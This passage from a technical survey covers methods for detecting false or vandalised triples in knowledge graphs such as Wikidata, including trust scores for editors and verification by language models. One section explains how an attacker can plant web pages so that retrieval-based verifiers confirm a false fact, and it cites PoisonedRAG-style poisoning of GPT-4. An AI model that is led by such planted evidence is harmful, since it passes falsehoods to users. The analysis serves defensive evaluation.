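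The competing programs scored 10.4 million edits from May and June 2016 in the order they arrived. Only 11,043 edits, about 0.1%, were labeled vandalism. The table shows the results for Buffaloberry, the winner. AUC is again the chance that a random bad edit ranks as more suspicious than a random good one. Random guessing across all edits would score about 0.001 on the precision-recall measure.

| Edits | AUC | Area under precision-recall curve |
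|---|---|---|
| All | 0.947 | 0.458 |
| Labels, descriptions and aliases | 0.997 | 0.634 |
| Statements and links to Wikipedia | 0.921 | 0.364 |
| By unregistered users | 0.938 | 0.613 |
| By registered users | 0.820 | 0.053 |

At a threshold of 0.5, Buffaloberry caught 26% of the vandalism, and 68% of the edits it flagged were vandalism. By these figures, it flagged only about one good edit in 7,700, a far lower false-alarm rate than that of the embedding detectors. But much of the vandalism was crude. Crescenzi, Fernandez and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Production Oriented Approach for Vandalism Detection in Wikidata* that Buffaloberry measured features such as the share of offensive words, the mix of capital letters and the country of unregistered users, but not how common a statement's relation and value are. A well-written false birthplace from a registered account would show few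 of these signs, and Buffaloberry did correspondingly worse on statements and on edits by registered users.

Early detectors depended heavily on who the editor was. Sarabadani and colleagues trained one on edits from 2015 for ORES, Wikimedia's scoring service. It scored 0.01 on the precision-recall measure when it used only general counts of what an edit changed. Adding facts about the editor, such as the age of the account, raised the score to 0.387, and using every feature raised it to 0.403. With all features, patrollers could have found 89% of the vandalism by reviewing about 2% of edits. Part of the gain from editor features comes from the labels. Sarabadani and colleagues counted every edit by a trusted user as harmless, even if another editor had undone it, so a detector that learned to rate those users' edits as harmless would match the labels.

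Better content analysis has since narrowed the gap. Graph2Text, a detector by Trokhymovych and colleagues, replaces the identifiers in each changed triple with their English labels. A multilingual language model then scores the resulting text, and a second classifier combines that score with information about the edit and the editor. A version without editor information did about as well as one that used only the edit's metadata and the editor's details. The full version reached an AUC of 0.924 on edits from 2023. To find 99% of the edits that others later undid, patrollers would need to review 29% of all edits with Graph2Text, compared with 55% with ORES.

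Wikimedia has now put this detector into service. Wikimedia is closing ORES and replacing it with Lift Wing, a newer platform for running models (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Move Wikidata tools to Lift Wing*). Its paid data service asked for Graph2Text to run on Lift Wing (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Q2 FY2025-26 Goal*). Since July 2026, the detector has scored new Wikidata edits as they arrive, and the scores are available in a public stream (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Add Wikidata RevertRisk predictions to mediawiki.page_revert_risk_prediction_change*).

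The operator of a KG-RAG system that uses Wikidata could therefore hold back triples from high-risk edits without building a detector. The score predicts whether other editors will undo an edit, not whether the fact is false. If nobody noticed past false birthplaces, they appear in the training data as good edits.

### Trusted accounts and honest newcomers

An accident in the WSDM competition suggests what a compromised account could do. On 19 June 2016, a highly reputable user made 1,287 slightly incorrect edits with an automatic tool, and another editor later rolled them back. These edits made up 12% of the labelled vandalism in the test data. Buffaloberry's AUC was 0.947, and Crescenzi and colleagues, who had expected 0.98 to 0.99, initially looked for a mistake in their own code. Without the user's edits, the AUC would have been 0.988, which implies an AUC of only about 0.64 on those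 edits, not far above guessing.

Heindorf and colleagues suggest sending a user's edits for review when the user's behaviour suddenly changes. That would probably catch a user who made over a thousand edits in one day, but it would be much less likely to catch a stolen account that changed one birthplace.

A small number of false facts changes a website's accuracy score just as little. If an attacker falsifies ten of the 10,000 facts on a compromised site, the site's accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, so its vote for the false birthplace counts almost as much as its votes for true facts.

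Sarabadani and colleagues describe an earlier study of Freebase in which a user's past share of correct statements didn't help predict whether later ones would be correct, but the user's areas of expertise did. A filter could therefore keep a separate reputation for each subject, so that hundreds of correct football results would earn an editor no extra trust for edits about chemists' lives. An attacker would have to build a reputation in the subject of the planned falsehood, which takes longer but is still possible.

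Distrust of new accounts mostly affects honest people. Sarabadani and colleagues acknowledge that their detector was strongly weighted against new and anonymous editors, whatever the quality of their work. Trokhymovych and colleagues compared how often detectors flag different groups:

| Detector | Anonymous against registered users | New against experienced registered users |
|---|---|---|
| ORES | 5.69 times as often | 1.37 times |
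| Graph2Text | 4.43 times | 1.24 times |
| Content only | 2.07 times | 1.08 times |

Some of this difference is justified, because anonymous edits are more often vandalism. But undoing newcomers' edits drives them away, which leaves fewer people to correct the graph's errors. Trokhymovych and colleagues still chose the full detector over the content-only version, because it was more accurate and works when content information is missing. An attacker can escape much of the extra suspicion by registering an account, making harmless edits and waiting, whereas an honest newcomer has no reason to plan ahead.

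## Checking triples with language models

A source's reputation helps little when a triple's only source is new or when a false edit comes from a trusted account. A language model can check the claim itself. It may have learned in training that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, which contradicts (Marie Curie, born in, Kraków), or it can compare the triple with a biography. Neither method requires a schema, a mined rule or an embedding, so the check also works on an entity just added to the graph.

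### From triple to verdict

A program first turns the triple into a sentence, such as "Marie Curie was born in Kraków." Many graphs use bare identifiers for entities and run-together names for relations, so the program often needs a language model even for this step. A mistake in the sentence can make the verdict wrong. If the triple gives Curie's birthplace as Warsaw, Indiana, and the program writes only "Warsaw", the verifier will approve a false triple.

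The program then prompts a model to judge whether the sentence is true, either directly or after fetching evidence. To find evidence, it generates search questions, collects pages and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. "Where was Marie Curie born?" should lead to biographies that give Warsaw, while "Was Marie Curie born in Kraków?" tends to return pages that mention Kraków.

The model returns a verdict, usually "true" or "false", and often a reason. An operator can check the reason, such as "the biography gives Warsaw", against the passage. The program can also combine verdicts from several models, for example by majority vote.

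### The FactCheck benchmark

Shami, Marchesin and Silvello (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation*, tested each of these options on 13,530 triples. Their benchmark, FactCheck, combines three existing datasets:

| Dataset | Triples | Relations | Share true | Origin of the false triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 2,800 | 10 | 54% | True triples altered within the relation's domain and range |
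| YAGO | 1,386 | 16 | 99% | Errors in the graph, labelled by crowdworkers |
| DBpedia | 9,344 | 1,092 | 85% | Errors in the graph, labelled by at least three people per triple |

To gather evidence, a model wrote up to ten questions about each triple. A program searched Google for the triple's sentence and the three questions most similar to it, keeping up to 100 results per search. This produced 2,090,305 documents, about 155 per triple, though 13% had no usable text. Shami and colleagues removed pages from the graph's own sources, such as Wikipedia for DBpedia, because the article a triple came from can't confirm it independently. The program then chose the ten documents most similar to the sentence and split them into short passages for the prompt.

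They tested four open models, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, each with seven to nine billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The table gives separate F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for recognising true and false triples. The first four rows show the range across the five models. The votes used only the four open models, with three ways of breaking ties.

| Method | FactBench, true | FactBench, false | YAGO, true | YAGO, false | DBpedia, true | DBpedia, false |
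|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.52–0.75 | 0.71–0.74 | 0.42–0.82 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.56–0.85 | 0.29–0.36 |
| Structured prompt | 0.48–0.77 | 0.70–0.73 | 0.51–0.88 | 0.02–0.03 | 0.48–0.87 | 0.23–0.37 |
| Structured prompt with solved examples | 0.49–0.81 | 0.71–0.76 | 0.53–0.92 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.36–0.89 | 0.20–0.36 |
| Retrieved web pages | 0.83–0.91 | 0.80–0.90 | 0.89–0.96 | 0.02–0.03 | 0.74–0.82 | 0.33–0.39 |
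| Vote after direct question | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 | 0.59–0.63 | 0.02 | 0.78–0.84 | 0.37 |
| Vote after retrieved web pages | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.02 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.39 |

Retrieved pages helped most on FactBench, whose false triples are type-consistent, like the Kraków triple. Scores there were around 0.9 for both classes, far better than a type check could achieve on such errors. But nearly half of FactBench's triples are false, a larger share than any working graph would have.

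On YAGO, every method scored about 0.02 for false triples, the same as random guessing. Shami and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards answering "true", but their other scores don't fit that explanation. When asked directly, Qwen2.5 scored only 0.42 for true triples, which implies it accepted just over a quarter of them. The main difficulty is that only about 14 of YAGO's 1,386 triples are false. With retrieved pages, Qwen2.5 appears to have caught about three of these while wrongly flagging around 180 true ones.

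DBpedia is probably the best guide to ordinary errors, because it has many relations and hundreds of real mistakes. Among models given retrieved pages, Qwen2.5 again had the highest score for false triples, 0.39. Its scores for false and true triples imply that it caught about 59% of the false triples and flagged about a quarter of the true ones. Only about 29% of the triples it flagged were false.

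Shami and colleagues conclude that language models are not yet stable or reliable enough to validate real knowledge graphs. Results vary widely with the model, the prompt and the graph. For example, adding solved examples to the prompt raised Mistral's score for true triples on FactBench from 0.68 to 0.81, but lowered GPT-4o mini's on DBpedia from 0.56 to 0.36. Retrieving pages is steadier but still unreliable, as the DBpedia false alarms show. It is also too slow for a filter that runs while a user waits. Reading the evidence took under three seconds per triple, but collecting it took about six minutes.

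These results are a weaker guide to current models, since all five models tested were small and dated from 2024 or earlier. A stronger model may encode more facts and process evidence more accurately, but it would still need a very low false-alarm rate to be useful on a graph as clean as YAGO.

### SHARP and the value of a plan

FactCheck's retrieval method collects all its evidence before the model reads any of it, so the model can't search again if the first pages are about another person with the same name. *Schema-Aware Planning with Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (Ma, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes SHARP, a system that lets its model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, decide what to look up as it goes.

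SHARP starts by retrieving three worked investigations of similar triples from a collection of 200 that Ma and colleagues corrected by hand. It combines these with the schema to write a plan. For the Kraków triple, the plan might be to check what "born in" means and which classes it takes, look up Curie's neighbouring facts, then search for a biography. SHARP can call five tools:

- a lookup of an entity's description or a relation's meaning, domain and range
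- a search for an entity's facts that bear on the relation
- a search for paths of up to three links between the head and tail
- a search of Wikipedia
- a general web search

After each result, the model chooses its next step. If it hasn't reached a verdict after ten turns, it has to give one, using its initial assessment if the evidence doesn't help.

In tests, Ma and colleagues removed the triple being checked from the graph's results, along with its inverse and any equivalent under another name. An operator needs to do the same, because otherwise an injected fact could serve as evidence for itself.

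SHARP was tested on two benchmarks, FB15K-237 (a version of FB15k) and Wikidata5M-Ind (drawn from Wikidata). Each had three test sets of 1,000 triples, half of them false. The false triples were made by swapping in an entity of the same type, and any that turned out to be true were removed by hand. SHARP classified 87.1% of triples correctly on FB15K-237 and 93.6% on Wikidata5M-Ind. RotatE, an embedding model, scored 66.6% and 50.8%. Its score on Wikidata5M-Ind is about what guessing would give, because the benchmark's test entities don't occur in its training data.

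Ma and colleagues also removed one component at a time:

| Version | Accuracy, FB15K-237 | Accuracy, Wikidata5M-Ind |
|---|---|---|
| Full SHARP | 87.1% | 93.6% |
| Without worked investigations | 81.0% | 86.8% |
| Without the schema-based plan | 77.9% | 79.1% |
| Without graph tools | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| Without Wikipedia and web search | 75.7% | 80.5% |

The graph tools added 9 to 10 percentage points beyond what the model got from text, which is some evidence that a graph's structure helps a verifier. It is less clear that planning helps. SHARP outperformed a version that read the same sources in a single pass, but it also used much more computation, averaging 9.8 turns per triple on FB15K-237.

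SHARP's accuracy and F1 scores together imply that it caught about 92% of false triples on FB15K-237 but also flagged 17% of true ones. On Wikidata5M-Ind, the implied rates are 98% and 11%. At the Wikidata5M-Ind rates, checking a graph of a million triples with 100 injected facts would produce about 98 correct flags and 110,000 false alarms.

The test triples may also have been easier to reject than an attacker's. One listed *Gliricidia*, a genus of plants, as the parent group of Kemp's thicket rat. Both are biological groups, so the triple passes a type check, but the model could reject it from general knowledge. A web search found no connection between them, which also counted against the triple. An attacker would choose a more believable claim and could publish a page to support it.

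The evidence SHARP gives for its verdicts also needs checking, because it can be inadequate even when the verdict is correct. Ma and colleagues read the evidence behind 100 correct verdicts and found that it supported the verdict in 84 of them.

### Relying only on documents

A verifier can try to avoid relying on the model's faulty memory by having the model judge only the text it is given. Adam and Kliegr (2024), in *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs*, give the model a triple and a passage and ask whether the passage directly proves the triple, contains some indication that it is true, or doesn't support it. They count only direct proof as confirmation, and the program saves the passage as a reference.

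They tested the method with Llama 3 70B on BioRED-Verify, a dataset they built from 600 abstracts of biomedical papers. It has 1,719 true statements about correlations, such as between a chemical and a disease, and as many false ones made by replacing an entity with another of the same type. Of the statements the model confirmed, 88% were true (precision), and it confirmed 44% of all the true ones (recall).

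The method is much less useful as a filter. Based on the published counts, flagging every statement the model failed to confirm would catch 94% of the false statements but also flag 56% of the true ones. Adam and Kliegr intended the method for finding missing references, where a failure to confirm does little harm, and they say even this use needs human oversight.

Most of the wrong confirmations happened because the passage supported only part of the statement. A page that describes Curie's birth and mentions Kraków elsewhere could produce the same error. The model also sometimes went beyond the text. In a separate trial on Wikidata, GPT-4 confirmed from a passage that bioluminescence differs from phosphorescence. The passage didn't mention phosphorescence, as GPT-4's own answer stated. Telling a model to use only the document therefore doesn't guarantee that it will.

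### When two models must agree

A pipeline can also require agreement between models before it accepts a triple. Stephen and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, built a graph from a neuroscience textbook. One model extracted the triples, and two models from different developers, gpt-oss-20b and Mistral-Nemo-12B, judged whether each triple was accurate in the context of the book. The pipeline kept the 6,157 triples that both models judged accurate and dropped the other 1,843, or 23%.

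Stephen and Jha call the dropped triples faulty, but they don't report checking how many of them were false or how many false triples remained. The number of dropped triples alone therefore can't show whether the filter was accurate or just strict.

Suppose a triple is accepted only if two language models both accept it, and each model accepts 10% of false triples. If their errors are independent, they both accept only 1% of false triples, but if they make the same errors, they both accept 10%, the same as one model alone. Requiring agreement can also reject more true triples. If each model rejects 10% of true triples and their errors are independent, 19% of true triples are rejected.

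In FactCheck, Shami and colleagues found that the four open models shared much of their knowledge and many of their mistakes, which may explain why voting seldom beat the best single model. The models agreed more often when given retrieved evidence, with two-against-two ties falling from 14–26% of triples to 6–9%. But the models were given the same pages, so their agreement partly reflects the content of those pages.

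Comparing a triple with its source text can fail completely in GraphRAG, where the source may be an attacker's page. If that page gives Kraków as Curie's birthplace, two models that compare the triple with the page should both approve it. *GraphMERT* (2025), which describes a graph-building method that Stephen and Jha also used, checks triples against their source but requires the source to be trustworthy. An open collection of web pages doesn't meet that requirement, though a textbook may.

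### Obscure facts, recent changes and wording

Language models verify famous facts best, but an attacker can choose obscure ones. On DBpedia, Shami and colleagues found lower error rates for common knowledge than for less popular facts. *AgentKGV* (2026), which presents another verifier that rewrites its searches as it goes, identifies the same weakness in specialised relations that rarely appear in training data. Facts about places may be a particular problem. Shami and colleagues grouped the errors on DBpedia by type, and 1,729 of Gemma 2's 2,960 errors fell into a group about geography and nationality. The grouping is rough because it relied on the models' own explanations of their mistakes.

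Searching for evidence helps only if someone has written the fact down in a form the program can find. *Bridging Structure and Semantics* (2026) reports that a search of Wikipedia found no sentences expressing many of the triples in FB15k. A verifier that treats missing text as evidence against a triple will therefore reject many true facts about obscure people. One that falls back on the language model's output may accept a false but plausible birthplace because nothing contradicts it. Ma and colleagues found both problems in SHARP. Of its 128 errors on one FB15K-237 test set, 37 came from missing evidence and 18 from accepting a false triple because it seemed plausible.

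When a fact has changed since a model's training, such as who a company's chief executive is, the model may reject the true triple and approve the outdated one. A web search can correct this, but it may also return old pages. The FactCheck benchmark counts a DBpedia triple as true if it was supported when the graph was copied in 2015, so a verifier that reads newer pages can be scored as wrong for a correct answer.

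Small changes in wording can matter as much as missing knowledge. When Shami and colleagues replaced the direct question with a structured prompt, Llama 3.1's score for true DBpedia triples fell from 0.81 to 0.53, and adding solved examples raised it only to 0.69. Adam and Kliegr's model sometimes failed to confirm a true statement because the abstract used a slightly different name for the same thing. An operator who changes the prompt or the model therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate again.

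### Pages planted for the verifier

An attacker who gets a false triple into a graph through a web page has already published evidence for it. Adam and Kliegr's web-search method takes the top five Google results for the words of the triple and reads each page paragraph by paragraph. When it finds a paragraph that supports the triple, it saves that paragraph and moves on to the next page. One supporting paragraph is enough to confirm the triple. They assume that sources seldom contradict themselves, which is reasonable for honest pages. But if the attacker's page is among the five results, the method can confirm the false value, Kraków, and save that page as a reference, even if the other four results give Warsaw.

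FactCheck's method puts passages from up to ten documents into the prompt, which gives the model a better chance of detecting the contradiction. However, the program selects both questions and documents by how closely they resemble the triple's sentence, so a page that states "Marie Curie was born in Kraków" should score very well. The triple's fixed form may help the attacker by making the verifier's search easy to predict. For an obscure chemist, the planted page may be the only relevant result.

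Research on fact-checking ordinary text shows that this threat is realistic. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) cites an earlier attack on question answering, PoisonedRAG, in which five planted passages per question succeeded against GPT-4 at least 90% of the time. To fool a fact-checker, the planted text has to rank highly in the search and be coherent enough to mislead the model that gives the verdict. The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) also describes attacks that push genuine evidence out of the search results, so an attacker might not need text that is more convincing than Curie's biographies.

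Excluding the page a triple came from, as Shami and colleagues did with the graph's own sources, removes the simplest version of the attack. It requires a provenance record, and it fails if the attacker has put the claim on a second site. Adam and Kliegr's other search method is harder to exploit, because it consults only references cited in the relevant Wikipedia article. It took nearly 25 minutes to check five statements, and it offers little for people without an article. (A later section covers agents that accept false graph data while answering a question.)

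No known published study tests a triple verifier against deliberately planted facts, with or without supporting web pages. The false triples in FactCheck, SHARP's test sets and BioRED-Verify are either accidental errors or artificial swaps, and nobody had planted web pages to support them. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) comes closest. It injects faults such as missing fields, duplicate identifiers and circular links into argument graphs, and compares a language-model reviewer with an ordinary validation program. It argues that the reviewer can't serve as a gate because it lacks the program's guarantees. But those faults break the graph's structural rules, which the Kraków triple follows.

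## Testing a filter on random and realistic errors

In the FactCheck benchmark, language models that read web pages were far better at detecting FactBench's artificial errors than the real ones in DBpedia. FactBench also has a larger share of false triples, which explains some of the gap. But any test result depends on how the false triples were produced, so a recall of 90% means little without that information.

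### Four sources of test errors

A tester who wants to know whether a filter catches false birthplaces can get false triples in four ways:

| Source | Example | What the test can show |
|---|---|---|
| Random corruption | (Marie Curie, born in, Radium) | Whether the filter catches absurd triples |
| Type-consistent replacement | (Marie Curie, born in, Kraków) | Whether it can tell the true tail from others of the same class |
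| Output of a faulty model | (Marie Curie, born in, Paris), if a completion model predicts Paris | Whether it catches that model's mistakes |
| Hand-labelled sample | Any error already in the graph | How it does on the graph's own errors |

Random corruption is the easiest way to make test errors, because a program can replace an entity in a fact with one drawn at random from the whole graph. Most of the resulting triples are absurd and fail a type check, like (New Orleans, located in, Barack Obama), an example from Cai and Wang's *KBGAN* (2017).

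Real mistakes are often harder to catch than random ones. *An assertion and alignment correction framework for large scale knowledge bases* cites two studies in which most wrong triples came from confusion between entities, often ones with similar names. A type check would accept Manchester United in place of Manchester City, for example, because both are football clubs. Type-consistent replacement, which swaps in a random entity of the right class, produces errors closer to these, but the results can still be implausible, such as a village in Peru as Curie's birthplace.

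A tester can get errors from a model by hiding the tail of a true triple, having a completion model fill the gap and keeping the wrong answers. The tester can also run an extraction program on a set of texts and keep the triples that the texts don't support. These errors tend to be plausible, but they reflect the weaknesses of the program that made them. A filter built on a similar model probably shares those weaknesses, so it will do badly on these errors.

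Only a hand-labelled sample contains errors that the graph really has, but most of the labelling effort goes into true triples. FactCheck's YAGO sample, for example, contains too few false triples to estimate recall reliably.

### Three ways to set up the test

Paulheim compared evaluation designs as well as refinement methods in his survey. Senaratne, Omran and colleagues (2023), in *TRIC*, summarise three of them.

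With a partial gold standard, people label part of the graph, and the tester compares the filter's decisions with their labels. If that part is a random sample, the tester can estimate precision, recall and the false-alarm rate on the graph's own errors. The work of labeling limits the sample size.

With a silver standard, the tester treats the graph itself as correct and adds artificial errors. This takes little work at any scale, and most of the detectors in earlier sections were tested this way. However, as with the dementia graph, the test counts the graph's own errors as true triples. *CoDEx* (Safavi and Koutra, 2020) found many nonsensical triples, such as one in which a politician called Jobs works for a county called God, in NELL-995, a benchmark used to test CAGED and ADKGD.

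Even a fairly clean graph has this problem. *Correcting Knowledge Base Assertions* (2020) cites a 2006 estimate that 2.8% of Wikipedia, DBpedia's main source, is wrong. Suppose that 2.8% of a graph's triples are false, and a filter catches 90% of them without flagging any true ones. Measured against a silver standard, the filter would have a false-alarm rate of about 2.5%, although its true rate is zero.

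In a retrospective evaluation, people judge the triples that the filter flagged, as Melo and Paulheim did with PaTyBRED's 100 most suspicious triples. This measures precision on real errors with little work, but it can't measure recall because nobody checks the triples that the filter let through.

### Errors that resemble the truth

Liu, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Knowledge Graph Error Detection with Contrastive Confidence Adaption*, measured how much the choice of errors affects two detectors: CAGED, which compares a triple with its neighbours, and TransE, which scores a triple by distance. They added errors to FB15K-237 and WN18RR until 5% of the triples were false.

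In one version, the errors were made by replacing a head or tail at random. In the other, the replacements came from entities that occur as tails of the same relation, with a preference for those whose descriptions resemble the original's. Kraków would then be more likely than Lima to replace Warsaw. The table gives each detector's precision among the triples it ranked as most suspicious.

| Detector and errors | FB15K-237, top 1% | FB15K-237, top 5% | WN18RR, top 1% | WN18RR, top 5% |
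|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGED, random | 94.5% | 75.8% | 79.5% | 48.6% |
| CAGED, similar | 63.3% | 36.7% | 65.7% | 38.4% |
| TransE, random | 90.4% | 72.6% | 63.0% | 43.4% |
| TransE, similar | 61.1% | 30.3% | 50.3% | 36.1% |

Precision in the top 5% again equals recall. On FB15K-237, CAGED found about 76% of the random errors but only 37% of the similar ones. The drop was smaller on WN18RR, where both detectors already missed more than half of the random errors.

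Some of the triples counted as similar errors may have been true. Liu and colleagues give (George Lopez, profession, Disc jockey) as a real error in FB15K-237 because Lopez is a comedian, but a person can have both professions. Swapping one profession for another can also produce a true triple, and they describe no check for this. The figures for similar errors may therefore be somewhat too low.

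### What entity descriptions add

CCA, Liu and colleagues' detector, uses text as well as the graph. To check (Marie Curie, born in, Kraków), it hides the tail, Kraków, and has BERT, a 2018 language model, predict the missing entity from Curie's name, her description and the name of the relation. A second network makes the same prediction from a sample of the graph's other facts about Curie. CCA then repeats both steps with the head, Marie Curie, hidden instead. If the networks give the triple's own entities a low probability, the triple is suspect.

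CCA also compares the vectors from the two networks, because a mismatch between the text and the graph suggests an error. It combines these signals into a single ranking and, like CKRL, gives doubtful triples less weight during training. Descriptions help only if they contain information relevant to the triple. A description that gives Curie's birthplace as Warsaw would count against Kraków, but one that only calls her a Polish-French physicist fits both cities.

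Liu and colleagues then tested each detector separately on random errors, similar errors and the mistakes of a completion model. These are the precision figures for the top 5%, with KG-BERT, an earlier model that reads only text, for comparison:

| Detector | FB15K-237, random | FB15K-237, similar | FB15K-237, model's mistakes | WN18RR, random | WN18RR, similar | WN18RR, model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
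| TransE | 72.6% | 30.4% | 12.5% | 43.4% | 35.1% | 31.4% |
| CAGED | 75.8% | 33.1% | 12.6% | 48.6% | 38.8% | 37.3% |
| KG-BERT | 67.4% | 33.6% | 19.9% | 80.6% | 63.3% | 59.9% |
| CCA | 76.8% | 45.3% | 24.0% | 80.7% | 65.7% | 54.5% |

(Liu and colleagues print slightly different figures for similar errors in their two comparisons. CAGED's on FB15K-237, for instance, is 36.7% in one and 33.1% in the other.)

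On FB15K-237, CCA found 12 percentage points more of the similar errors than CAGED. It still missed over half of them, and by these figures it flagged about 2.9% of the true triples. Descriptions made a much bigger difference on WN18RR, possibly because WordNet's descriptions are dictionary definitions, which often mention the word that the triple links to.

Liu and colleagues also tested CCA with parts removed, using an equal mix of the three kinds of error. On WN18RR, precision in the top 5% fell from 73.3% to 42.3% without the prediction from text, but only to 72.6% without the prediction from the graph. On FB15K-237, it fell from 53.5% to 41.4% without text and to 47.5% without the graph. Entities average about 45 links in FB15K-237 and fewer than five in WN18RR, so the graph's structure seems to help only when entities have many links.

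A false triple linking the actress Lauren Tom to the series *The Venture Bros.* shows the same effect within FB15K-237. The two entities have just 15 and 17 links. CCA ranked the triple among the 2.2% most suspicious in the graph, while CAGED, which relies on structure, placed it only in the top 35%.

Liu and colleagues made what they call "adversarial noise" from the mistakes of a completion model. They trained TransE on part of the graph, had it complete triples from the rest, and picked one of its ten best answers at random to make each error. They didn't adapt the errors to a particular detector or pick them to change the answer to a question. The test is useful for a graph whose builder fills gaps automatically, but it doesn't measure how well a filter would work against an attacker.

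The low scores of TransE and CAGED on these errors are also largely due to the method. TransE had already scored the errors as plausible, and CAGED includes TransE's distance in its own score. Some of the errors may be true facts missing from the graph, since completion models are designed to find such facts.

### Hard negatives checked by hand

Safavi and Koutra had addressed the problem of accidentally true "errors" in 2020 with a benchmark also called CoDEx. It consists of three graphs drawn from Wikidata. The two smaller ones, CoDEx-S and CoDEx-M, come with about 24,000 hard negatives, plausible triples that people checked and judged false.

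To find candidates, Safavi and Koutra had five embedding models predict the tails of triples. They kept a prediction if it was in a model's top ten, had the same type as the true tail and formed a triple not already in the graph. They labelled every candidate by hand, mostly using Wikipedia and Wikidata, and drew the hard negatives from those they judged false. The hard negatives include (Senegal, part of, Middle East) and (Vatican City, member of, UNESCO).

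The table shows how accurately the same five models, including TransE and ComplEx, separated true triples from equal numbers of false ones:

| False triples | CoDEx-S | CoDEx-M |
|---|---|---|
| Random tails | 97.2–97.5% | 97.7–98.6% |
| Tails drawn by how often they occur with the relation | 91.6–92.7% | 92.0–93.4% |
| Hard negatives | 82.9–84.3% | 79.7–82.6% |

The models made few mistakes on random tails, but on hard negatives they got about one triple in six wrong on the smaller graph and closer to one in five on the larger. The choice of errors can also change which detector looks best. On CoDEx-M, TransE had the highest accuracy of the five models on random tails (98.6%) and the lowest on hard negatives (79.7%).

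Hand-checking reduced the labelling problem but didn't remove it. Two outside annotators labelled 100 of the candidates and agreed with Safavi and Koutra on 89.5% of them on average. In most disagreements, Safavi and Koutra had labelled the triple true and the annotator had labelled it false, so Safavi and Koutra were more cautious than the annotators about calling triples false.

Their guidelines, however, require annotators to label a triple false if they find no reliable support for it, which ignores the open-world assumption. The guidelines also count "guitarist" as a false occupation for someone known mainly as a singer, even if that person plays the guitar. A filter that accepts the guitarist triple loses a point for an arguably correct decision.

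CoDEx also provides little information about obscure entities, because Safavi and Koutra removed poorly connected ones. Every entity has at least 15 links in CoDEx-S and 10 in CoDEx-M.

### Type-consistent errors on a large graph

Shirvani-Mahdavi, Akrami and Li (2025) used far more data in a more recent comparison, *On Large-Scale Evaluation of Embedding Models for Knowledge Graph Completion*. They tested four embedding models on a version of Freebase with over 100 million triples, and made type-consistent and type-violating errors from each true test triple. For a type-consistent error, they replaced an entity with the highest-ranked entity in an embedding model's predictions that shared at least one type with the original and formed a triple absent from the dataset. For a type-violating error, the replacement shared no type with the original.

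These are the accuracies on true triples and each kind of error, where guessing would score about 50%:

| Model | Tail, type-violating | Tail, type-consistent | Head, type-violating | Head, type-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 91% | 60% | 80% | 57% |
| DistMult | 94% | 61% | 93% | 58% |
| ComplEx | 95% | 62% | 94% | 59% |
| RotatE | 90% | 62% | 92% | 58% |

In a second version of the data, which represents facts involving more than two entities differently, accuracy on type-consistent errors was between 54% and 62%. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that the models mainly learn which types are compatible, rather than finer distinctions between entities of the same type. A type check can test this compatibility with much less computation.

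The false-alarm rate also depended on the type of error. ComplEx accepted 94% of the true triples when the false tails violated types, but only 61% when they were type-consistent. The true triples were the same in both tests, so the difference must come from the thresholds, which Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues set using validation errors. A threshold set using random errors would flag few true triples but miss many plausible false ones, while one set using plausible errors would flag about 39% of the true triples.

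Accuracy on type-consistent errors may be higher than the table shows, because nobody checked by hand that the errors were false. The method uses the best-ranked candidate of the right type as the error, and that candidate is also the most likely to be a true fact missing from Freebase.

Another experiment by Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues shows that this can happen. They trained the models on a random 10% of the data, had them predict missing entities, and scored the predictions first against that 10% and then against the whole dataset. The mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank) was 4% to 7% higher with the whole dataset, because some predictions that had counted as wrong were in the other 90%.

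Unchecked labels may therefore explain part of the gap between these results and the accuracy of around 80% on CoDEx-M. But CoDEx-M is also a much smaller graph with better-connected entities.

### Wrong relations, dates and missing values

The tests so far mostly replace one entity with another, but an attacker can also change a relation, a date or a name. TRIC, a program by Senaratne and colleagues, creates 15 kinds of error. It removes randomly chosen triples from the graph, infers the types of the entities, and then adds corrupted versions of the triples, taking replacements from the graph. By default, it corrupts 1% of the triples and divides the errors equally among the 15 kinds, so a graph of a million triples gets about 667 of each.

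Given a triple that links two people as spouses, TRIC can replace either person with someone else, change the relation from marriage to parenthood, or replace one spouse with London. It can also give London a date of birth, change a person's date of birth to "Sarah", or leave the date blank. Senaratne and colleagues report no results for any detector on these errors.

Nine of the 15 kinds of error break a type or format rule or repeat an existing value. With the default settings, a filter could therefore reach 60% recall without catching any false marriages between two people. A tester can avoid this misleading result by reporting recall separately for each kind of error or by changing the proportions, which TRIC allows. TRIC picks replacements at random within a type, so even its well-formed errors may be less plausible than an attacker's.

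### How rarity lowers precision

Tests usually make 5% or 50% of the triples false, but an attacker may need to inject only a few. Suppose a graph has 1,000,000 triples, 1,000 of them false, and a filter has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. It flags 900 false triples and 49,950 true ones, so only 1.8% of the flagged triples are false.

The same filter looks far better when false triples are more common:

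| Share of triples that are false | False triples flagged | True triples flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 25,000 | 94.7% |
| 5% | 45,000 | 47,500 | 48.6% |
| 2.8% | 25,200 | 48,600 | 34.1% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |

In the last row, the filter would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% for half of the flagged triples to be false. None of the detectors Liu and colleagues tested comes close on similar errors. At CCA's rates on FB15K-237, about 45% recall and a 2.9% false-alarm rate, only 1.5% of flagged triples would be false.

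### A test protocol

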